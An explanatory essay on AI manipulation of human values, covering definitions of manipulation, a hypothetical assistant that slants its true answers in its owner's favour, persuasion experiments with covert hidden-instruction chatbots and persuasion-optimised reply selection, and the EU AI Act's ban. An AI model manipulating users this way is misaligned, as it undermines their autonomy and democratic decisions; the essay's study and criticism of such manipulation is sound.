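# Legal and technical protections against AI manipulation of human values

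## What it means to manipulate someone's values

Hundreds of millions of people talk with AI assistants every week, and they ask for advice about health, money, quarrels with their partners and what they ought to do. An assistant that people consult this often may influence not only what they buy or how they vote but also, over time, what they care about. Legislators, AI developers and researchers have enacted or proposed protections against the abuse of this influence. Legal protections include the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, duties to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and proposed rights over one's own mind. Technical ones include training methods that remove a system's incentive to change its users, and tests of how hard it tries to persuade them. All of these protections depend on some idea of what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree a good deal about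 that.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how an AI model influences people, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by whether the influence works through the person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

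Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason about the matter, while rational persuasion uses relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Value manipulation is manipulation that targets what a person cares about in the long run, rather than a single belief or decision.

Deception, coercion and nudging lie close by. Suppose that the company behind an assistant wants a user to renew her subscription.

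| Kind of influence | How it works | What the assistant might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and reasons open to scrutiny | Lists what she used last month and what rivals charge |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens her capacity to reason | Makes her feel guilty about leaving |
| Deception | Plants a false belief | Invents a discount that ends tonight |
| Coercion | Restricts her options until one is left that makes sense | Locks her files until she pays |
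| Nudging | Rearranges the choice and leaves every option open | Ticks the renewal box in advance |

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Nudges are harder to classify. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) sorts them by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit or correct a weakness in people's decision-making. By these criteria, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria so that people take it without thinking probably is, even if the benefit may justify it.

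Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation always causes because it subverts the person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Susser and colleagues likewise hold that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because someone manipulated into eating well and exercising is healthier but no longer understands why he does what he does. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, meaning able to govern their own life, and that only empirical tests can show whether a given technology takes autonomy away. The dispute matters for regulation because a rule against the process can be based on what the system did, while a rule against the outcome, which is mainly how the European Union's AI Act works, needs evidence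 that harm followed or was likely to.

### Must manipulation be hidden, or intended?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a vulnerability in a person's decision-making in a way the person is not conscious of and could not easily discover. Unlike the other definitions, this one explains why people who find out afterwards feel played. Persuasion and coercion are both open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

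People call some tactics manipulative even when they are easy to notice. When a mother guilt-trips her son by sighing that she will spend the holiday alone again, he knows exactly what she is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging and peer pressure as further examples. Manipulation therefore doesn't seem to require hidden tactics or even a hidden intention, since a teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting one.

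Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a covert attempt that has failed. Once the son sees the tactic, they argue, it becomes one more thing for him to weigh. This isn't very convincing, because he may see the tactic and still cancel his trip. Noggle (1996) notes in a footnote to *Manipulative Actions* that a person can be quite aware that someone is playing on their emotions and still be manipulated. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires, which seems about right. A sufficiently clear label would prevent all manipulation only if manipulation had to be hidden. Guilt trips can work in plain view, so some manipulation will survive disclosure.

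On Noggle's own account, to manipulate someone is to try to lead them astray by moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards for each. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant; a desire should fit what the person thinks there is reason to do; an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulation does not require lying. Noggle's cases include true but irrelevant facts that distract, and a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes to salaries and overheads.

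Noggle judges whether an influence is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. On this view, a racist who sincerely thinks that racial fear is reasonable does not manipulate people when he spreads it, although he does something else that may be worse. It is unclear how to apply this to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a page and keeps whichever raises engagement. It may settle on influences that nobody chose, but that anyone would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation does not require intention, while others conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate, or does so only in a loose sense. For Michael Klenk, the wrong lies in being careless about whether the method of influence shows people any reasons. Defining manipulation as bypassing or weakening someone's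 reasoning leaves out intention. This makes blame harder to assign, but it covers systems that nobody meant to be manipulative, which may well be the common case with AI.

### Behaviour, belief, preference and value

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, uses an example to distinguish distorted beliefs, value judgements and behaviour. Someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by persuading her that the land is degraded scrub. It might instead leave those beliefs alone and distort her value judgement by pressing her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs override environmental protection. Or she might keep both her beliefs and her values, but ask the assistant to draft a public comment and get one that misstates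 her position, which would distort only her behaviour.

Preferences sit between behaviour and values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference very broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something. In ordinary use, a preference depends on how a person currently understands the options. A planner might prefer the northern route for a road until she learns that owls live along it. Her values are the criteria she uses to compare the routes. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not just means to something else. Sharma and colleagues similarly describe them as guiding principles that hold across situations. New facts can therefore reverse a preference without changing the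 value behind it.

The levels affect one another, often with a delay. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman point out that a preference distorted today may change behaviour much later, so a law that covers only changes in behaviour may not apply when the manipulation happens.

A change of values is also unusually hard to notice. The woman who believed in the scrubland can check her belief by looking at the trees, but she would have to judge a change in her values by the values that changed. She would find her new view sensible and her old one naive, and see no reason to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general difficulty that a manipulated person's reflection on her desires may be as tainted as the desires themselves, and that appealing to a higher level of reflection only moves the problem up a step.

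There is some evidence that people may not notice or object when a chatbot changes their values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated chatbots that had shifted their moral judgements no less likable or convincing than neutral ones, though equal ratings are only indirect evidence that nobody noticed. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some users did express regret, including people who had sent messages written by the assistant and later felt that the words were not theirs, but these people still had the values that allowed them to object.

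### Which changes of values are legitimate

Forbidding AI systems to change anyone's values would be a mistake, because teachers, novels, friends and arguments change people's values all the time, often for the better. In an example from Noggle, a speaker describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Although this works on the emotions, Noggle counts it as moral persuasion because the speaker is trying to move the listener towards the right standard. Under a total ban, an assistant could not offer a good argument against cruelty to a user who asked for one. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI and changing human values, says that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes of value or prevent legitimate ones. A protection therefore needs some way to distinguish legitimate changes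 from illegitimate ones.

One possible test is whether the person is aware of the process. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues cite the view that unconscious preference change is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want things, whereas learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. But the guilt trip showed that awareness is not enough, and upbringing suggests that it is not necessary either. A child who becomes honest by growing up in an honest household could not have described how it happened, yet few people would call her honesty illegitimate.

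Another test is whether the person would have endorsed the change beforehand, since her approval afterwards proves little. This test handles many cases well. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues mention people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. Such people would welcome help in losing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives a harder case. Tonya has decided, freely and after thought, to leave an abusive partner, but now she wavers, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Her earlier self would approve of the result, and Irving may even be right to do it, all things considered, but it would have been better to help her by honest means. Endorsement of the result therefore does not settle whether the method was acceptable. One could also ask the earlier self about the method, but people seldom have views about methods they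 have never encountered.

The third candidate is responsiveness to reasons, by which a change is legitimate if the person made it in response to relevant considerations and would have responded differently had those considerations been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* associates Fischer and Ravizza, Wolf, and Nelkin with the view that someone who cannot respond to reasons does not really govern herself. This is probably the best candidate, since it explains why education is legitimate and hypnosis is not. It is harder to apply when a person responds properly to every reason she is given but someone else chooses which reasons to give her.

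### The assistant example

Suppose a woman uses a company's AI assistant every day for a year, asking about her work, the news, a medical test and her children's school. Everything it tells her is true, and it never threatens, flatters or hurries her. But when a question is about the company, or about who should decide a public matter that involves the company, the assistant brings up times when the company judged well and its critics judged badly, and leaves out most of the others.

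In January she would have wanted reasons, and a say, before she accepted the owner's decisions about what people may read or how her town uses its cameras. By December she thinks these decisions are best left to the owner. She holds this as a principle and can cite facts to support it. She has bought nothing and harmed no one, and it does not occur to her that she has been deliberately influenced.

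This can happen without a lie. Suppose the owner has made 100 decisions that affected the public, and 60 turned out well. Over the year, the assistant mentions 30 of the good ones and 2 of the bad. She has seen a success rate of 30 in 32, or about 94%, when the true rate is 60%. Her inference from what she saw is sound, but the sample is skewed, and she couldn't tell that from any single answer.

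It is unclear whether this is manipulation. The example involves no coercion or false statements. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency, and a reader could find none of them in the whole year's transcripts. But the influence is hidden, as Susser and colleagues require, and if the owner ordered the selection, it is a clear case of what Noggle calls manipulation by omission. The example leaves open whether anyone ordered it, since the slant might have emerged in training because users who trusted the owner stayed longer.

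The example fits the definition, though less clearly than a guilt trip does, because her capacity to reason is arguably intact and only its inputs are poor. But reasoning about someone's record includes noticing what is missing from it, and her main source of information has taken away her chances to do that.

A better objection is that every adviser has to choose what to mention, since nobody can say everything. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation answers a similar defence of nudges with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a passenger who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors. This reply works when an assistant's slant is deliberate. It is weaker when the assistant's training data merely contained more praise than criticism of its owner, and whether that counts as manipulation is unclear.

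Deference is not wrong in itself, as Sharma and colleagues stress. If the woman had seen all 100 decisions and concluded that 60% was good enough, nobody would have wronged her. A test that looked only at her opinions in December would give the same result in both cases.

### What any protection needs

Any protection for this woman must define manipulation to include the use of true statements as well as false ones, and changes to people's values as well as their behavior.

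A law against manipulation also needs a way to detect it. Noggle was pessimistic about this in 1996, because recognising manipulation requires knowing what the influencer believes, what attitudes he thinks proper for the other person, and what effect he expects to have. He suspected that this difficulty partly explains why the law prohibits little manipulation beyond fraud, perjury and similar deceptions, and he recommended relying on people's consciences. No one can safely rely on an AI assistant's conscience, but its conversations leave transcripts. An investigator could compare a year of transcripts from thousands of users with the owner's full record, although the owner is likely to hold the transcripts.

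Someone then has to act on what the investigator finds. The woman won't, because she is content, so a regulator, court or other outsider must act without a complaint from her. That outsider has to be independent of the wrongdoer. A good definition and a good method of detection will not help the woman much if the regulator needs the owner's permission to see the transcripts, needs the owner's money to pay its staff, or has itself spent the year taking advice from the same assistant.

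## How far AI systems have changed people's minds in experiments

Nobody has tested the assistant example in an experiment. Researchers have instead tested how far conversations with AI models change opinions, mostly political ones, in studies of more than 100,000 people. Opinions changed a good deal when the model argued openly and researchers paid people to take part, but hardly at all when a chatbot worked its arguments into people's everyday use of it for eight weeks. The few studies of values are small, and none followed people for much longer than two weeks.

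### What makes a single conversation persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was published in *Science* by researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and instructed the model to persuade the person of a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

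The models moved average agreement by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Telling them to recast the issue in moral terms, a technique from political psychology, was less effective than telling them only to be persuasive. Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one.

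Extra training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely downloadable models, and made a small one at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Developers without the resources of the richest companies can therefore build persuasive models too.

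Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The models received a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes nine details such as age and party. This is far less than an assistant knows about someone after a year of questions about her health, work and children, so we can't assume that personalisation would add as little there.

The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the newer of two GPT-4o versions was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that a model with all the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

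The persuasion does not seem to have come from false claims, though, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones. Limiting false claims would therefore not remove most of the effect, and the assistant in the example makes no false claims.

### Advertisements, debaters and petitions

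*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with political campaign advertisements, using seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots arguing the same case raised it by 20.3. Chatbots raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement. The advertisement figure is an adjusted one from an earlier study, because the video failed to play in this one.

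These numbers count people who came to hold a position, while the *Science* figures measure changes in average agreement, so the two aren't comparable. The comparison with video advertisements also somewhat favors the chatbots, because a seven-turn conversation takes longer than a video, and a voter who would never start such a conversation may see the same advertisement twenty times.

Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to supply facts, and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, it raised the persuasive effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but nearly halved that of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0. The benefit of supplying many facts probably depends on the model.

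Models have also out-persuaded elite debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. This advantage disappeared when the models were limited to human typing speed and message length, which again suggests that they persuade by making more claims.

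*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so an assistant could apparently change what people do without changing their opinions much, or the reverse.

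### Eight weeks of covert argument

Everyone in these experiments spent several minutes discussing a political topic with a model set up to change their minds. Few people use assistants this way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, and registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

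The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's own view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers chose this policy because few people have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about jobs or money.

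The table gives the results in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of attitudes in the group, and in plainer units.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
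| Median words about basic income per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.069 SD.

One reason is that participants seldom encountered the arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never come across the subject, so the researchers added to everyone's home page an economic news story and a set of suggested economic topics. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

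But the rarity of these arguments does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once because of the instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. A sentence or two in a conversation about something else is probably a weak argument.

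Timing may explain some of the remaining gap between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, though these people selected themselves. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the same share lasted here, the open effect would be 0.13 to 0.15 SD, about four times the covert effect rather than ten times.

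A shorter trial, which the researchers ran on the same platform before the main experiment, is closer to the assistant example. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, so the topic was certain to come up. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, cite supporting research, and not volunteer any harms. Other participants got a version that gave both sides. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later and a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD after about nine weeks.

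Covertly selecting evidence can therefore sway a user who is already discussing the subject. The woman in the assistant example asks about her town's cameras herself, so this trial is probably a better guide than the main experiment to how far one slanted answer would shift her opinion. Her assistant also keeps answering her questions, whereas the researchers withdrew their instruction after about a week.

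Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need to persuade openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and would drive users away. Their results give this some support. People in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, although they trusted and used it as much as others did. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A determined owner could also train it to persuade, as the *Science* team did.

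### What 0.034 standard deviations amounts to

Suppose that opinions on a proposal follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the population is evenly split, so the average person sits exactly on the line between for and against. Now move everyone 0.034 SD towards the proposal. The people who change sides are those who were less than 0.034 SD short of the line. The curve's height at its centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399 per SD, so their share of the population is

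0.034 × 0.399 ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4%.

This is close to the 1 percentage point that the researchers estimated for the hypothetical vote.

The average effect on one person is tiny. Someone at the 50th percentile of the population would move to just past the 51st. A randomly chosen user of the covert chatbot would be further towards that chatbot's side than a randomly chosen user of the ordinary one about 51 times in 100. A few people could have changed a lot without moving the average much, but nobody could tell from a single user's opinions that the chatbot had influenced her.

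In a close vote, by contrast, a 50–50 split becomes 51.4 to 48.6, a margin of 2.7 points, and many elections are decided by less. Among 10 million voters, about 136,000 people change sides, which changes the margin by about 271,000 votes.

This assumes that every voter uses the assistant and that it pushes them all the same way. If only a third of voters used it, the margin would move by 0.9 points. The confidence interval ranges from no change to 2.8% of people switching sides. Velez and colleagues deliberately chose basic income as an issue on which people would be easy to persuade, so they expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections.

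### How long changes last, and whether values change

The longest follow-up of opinions comes from the experiments with debaters, in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. The effect of a single conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a small part of it apparently lasted. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. Others read a fixed AI-written text. On a standard questionnaire afterwards, those who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than those who had read the text, by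 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Nobody had designed the models to do this, yet models from all three companies shifted people in the same direction. The difference was gone by the next task in the same session. People's values do not normally change and change back within half an hour, so the models probably affected what people had in mind rather than what they cared about.

Two studies of moral judgement found changes that lasted longer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one that reasoned from fixed moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Afterwards the groups differed by 0.90 SD in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 SD in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73 SD. The researchers take this as evidence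 that people had internalised the principles. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may only have remembered their earlier conclusions.

Teng and colleagues likewise retested 47 of their 53 participants on the scenes they had discussed. When the chatbot had argued for a stricter view, participants' average rating of an act's immorality rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. But the chatbot argued for strictness when someone's first rating was low and for leniency when it was high, and extreme first ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The researchers report checks that rule out this explanation, though only 26 people were in the stricter condition. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer did not change consistently, which is a reason to doubt that the chatbot changed anything as general as a value.

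The best evidence that AI can cause a lasting change in a general trait is for a welcome change, an increase in intellectual humility, which is roughly the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a reflective conversation led by an AI raised intellectual humility by about 0.4 SD, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. AI may also be able to make people less willing to question their views, but the study did not test this.

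### What the experiments leave out

No experiment has shown an AI system changing what people care about across situations and for months, as happens to the woman in the assistant example. A two-week change in how someone judges a dilemma is a smaller change than adopting a settled principle that decisions are best left to a company.

Exposure was also short. Eight weeks is long for this kind of research. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect their users, 992 people asked for advice daily for only five days.

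The effect of a year's exposure is hard to estimate. If the covert effect of 0.034 SD over eight weeks kept adding up at the same rate, it would reach about 0.22 SD after 52 weeks, enough to move about 9% of an evenly split population across the midpoint. But the effect in the social-media trial shrank by more than four fifths in about nine weeks, which implies that it halved roughly every four weeks. At that rate, eight weeks of steady exposure would produce three quarters of the maximum effect, so the total would level off near 0.045 SD, or 1.8% of people. The field experiment's weekly surveys showed no clear growth, which fits this lower estimate better. Yet the debaters' experiments found that about a seventh of the AI effect remained after months, far more than steady halving would leave. Some of each change may therefore last and accumulate, so the true figure could be anywhere between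 the two estimates.

The experiments also changed only one person's assistant at a time. Participants' friends, newspapers and other chatbots were unchanged and could correct a slanted impression. If most people in a country used the same slanted assistant, a friend whom the woman asked about the cameras would probably have had a year of the same slanted answers. This might multiply the effect, or people might notice the slant sooner because they all shared it. Researchers would struggle to find out which, because few people would be left to form a control group.

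## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, bans a short list of AI practices throughout the European Union, starting with manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2026. It probably does not protect the woman in the assistant example, because it requires a harmful decision and she has not made one.

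The ban is in Article 5(1)(a). The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, contains four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. That is, they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that the person would otherwise not have made.
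4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal chain from the technique to the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's legal commentary *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this chain as a fifth condition.

The fullest explanation of these terms is in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also wants courts and regulators to read the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher, so a company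 with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €1.4 billion.

### How the ban changed in drafting

The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, was much narrower. The Commission illustrated it with an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, with AI used to find the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought this example bordered on the fantastical.

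| | Draft of April 2021 | Final law of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Intent | Required ("in order to" distort behaviour) | Not required if the effect is there |
| Informed decision | Not mentioned | The technique must appreciably impair the ability to make one |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any kind, if significant |
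| Victims | The person or another person | Also groups |

Removing the intent requirement was probably the most useful change. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed out that few sellers would admit to wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. Sellers of digital products already disguise who their products are for, for instance by marketing spyware as a way to keep track of children. A regulator no longer has to disprove such a claim if the system does distort behaviour.

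Other changes made the ban harder to apply. The final law raised the threshold from harm to significant harm, and it also requires regulators to show that the technique impaired someone's ability to decide.

The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would have forbidden systems to exploit a person's known or predicted personality traits, but the final ban on exploiting vulnerabilities leaves personality out. Franklin and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on the Act, wanted to extend the Parliament's ban to all stable psychological characteristics, such as how suggestible someone is, because software can infer many of these from people's online likes, phone use and taste in music. The Commission gives messages tailored to someone's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique, but such messages are illegal only if they meet all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

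### Releasing or using a system

The assistant easily meets the first condition. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, whether free or paid, downloaded or accessed online. "Use" covers any later use of the system, including misuse. The ban applies both to providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and to deployers, who use it under their own authority for more than private purposes. The exemptions, notably for national security, do not cover an ordinary consumer product.

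The ban covers general-purpose chatbots. The Commission expects their providers to build in safeguards against manipulation that they can reasonably foresee, and to keep the system lawful for as long as it is in use. A provider that released a fair assistant in January and slanted it with an update in June would therefore not be excused because the original version was fair.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

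The Act does not define any of its three kinds of technique, so a lot depends on the Commission's definitions. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness. The classic cases are images that flash past too quickly to notice and words masked by other sounds, and the assistant uses neither. But the Commission also includes influence when the person is unaware of how it works, or of how it affects the way she makes decisions and forms her values and opinions. Franklin and colleagues had recommended nearly the same definition to replace a narrower one that covered only stimuli people do not perceive.

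One of the Commission's examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. An assistant that mentions half of its owner's good decisions and hardly any of the bad ones is arguably using misdirection.

Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. One example is background sound that makes users anxious. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so in principle it could apply to guilt trips, which are hard to fit into definitions of manipulation as hidden influence.

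The Commission says that the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if no person intended the manipulation. A system may have learned the techniques from its training data, or because people gave higher ratings to answers that used them. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions.

This exception matters if nobody ordered the assistant's slant. If the training data contained more praise than criticism of the owner, the owner could reasonably call the slant incidental. That claim would be harder to defend if training had rewarded the assistant for keeping users, and users who trusted the owner stayed longer. Franklin and colleagues describe a test under which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce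 it, and gains from it. The assistant might meet most of these conditions, but it would be difficult to show that it predicted the effect of leaving something out.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone. A chatbot that makes things up by mistake is usually not deceptive in this sense if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The assistant says nothing false, but the Commission points out that the Court of Justice has said in consumer law that accurate information may be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. If the court read the AI Act the same way, telling only the truth would be no defence, and a systematic slant would probably meet the second condition, either as misdirection or as misleading information.

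### Material distortion of behaviour

The Commission takes an informed decision to require knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. The woman lacks some of this knowledge because she does not know that the assistant selected the examples on which she bases her view of the owner.

An impairment is appreciable only if it is substantial, but neither the Act nor the Commission gives a number. The owner's lawyers could cite the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, and call that negligible. A regulator could cite the same team's trial on social media, in which a chatbot that selected its evidence moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. Neither figure quite answers the legal question, though, because both measure how far attitudes moved, while the Act's test is how much a person's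 ability to decide was impaired.

Regulators should normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. Where manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission lets them consider a particular individual instead. This is sensible for assistants, since each user gets a different set of answers over a year.

The rest of the condition is harder to meet. The impairment must lead to a decision that the person would otherwise not have made, and so far the woman has only changed her mind about who should decide things. A regulator might argue that she is now likely to skip the town meeting about the cameras, or to vote for a councillor who favours the company. This argument has some support, because the Commission counts behaviour as well as explicit decisions and does not require the effect to have already occurred. But the regulator would still have to show that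 the system is likely to have such an effect, and the example includes no act that could serve as evidence.

### Significant harm and its cause

Even if she skips the meeting, the ban applies only if this significantly harms someone or is likely to, and the example clearly fails that test. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Its examples include a chatbot that encourages self-harm, a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent on it and a chatbot that sells fraudulent products. To decide whether harm is significant, a regulator considers how severe it is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed.

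The woman's new deference may last for years, and the assistant may have many users like her. But she has suffered no injury, illness or loss of money. The Commission accepts that the listed harms may combine with wider harm to society, and the Act's preamble mentions democracy among the values that manipulation violates. Damage to democracy alone would probably not be enough for the ban to apply, because the Commission says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant.

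That requirement suits fraud, where each victim loses money, but it fits political influence poorly, because the harm may come from a tiny effect on many people. If everyone used the same assistant, even a shift as small as the one in the eight-week experiment could decide a close vote, but hardly any voters would have suffered significant harm. Regulators consider the number of people affected when judging how serious a harm is, but apparently that number can't replace harm to individuals.

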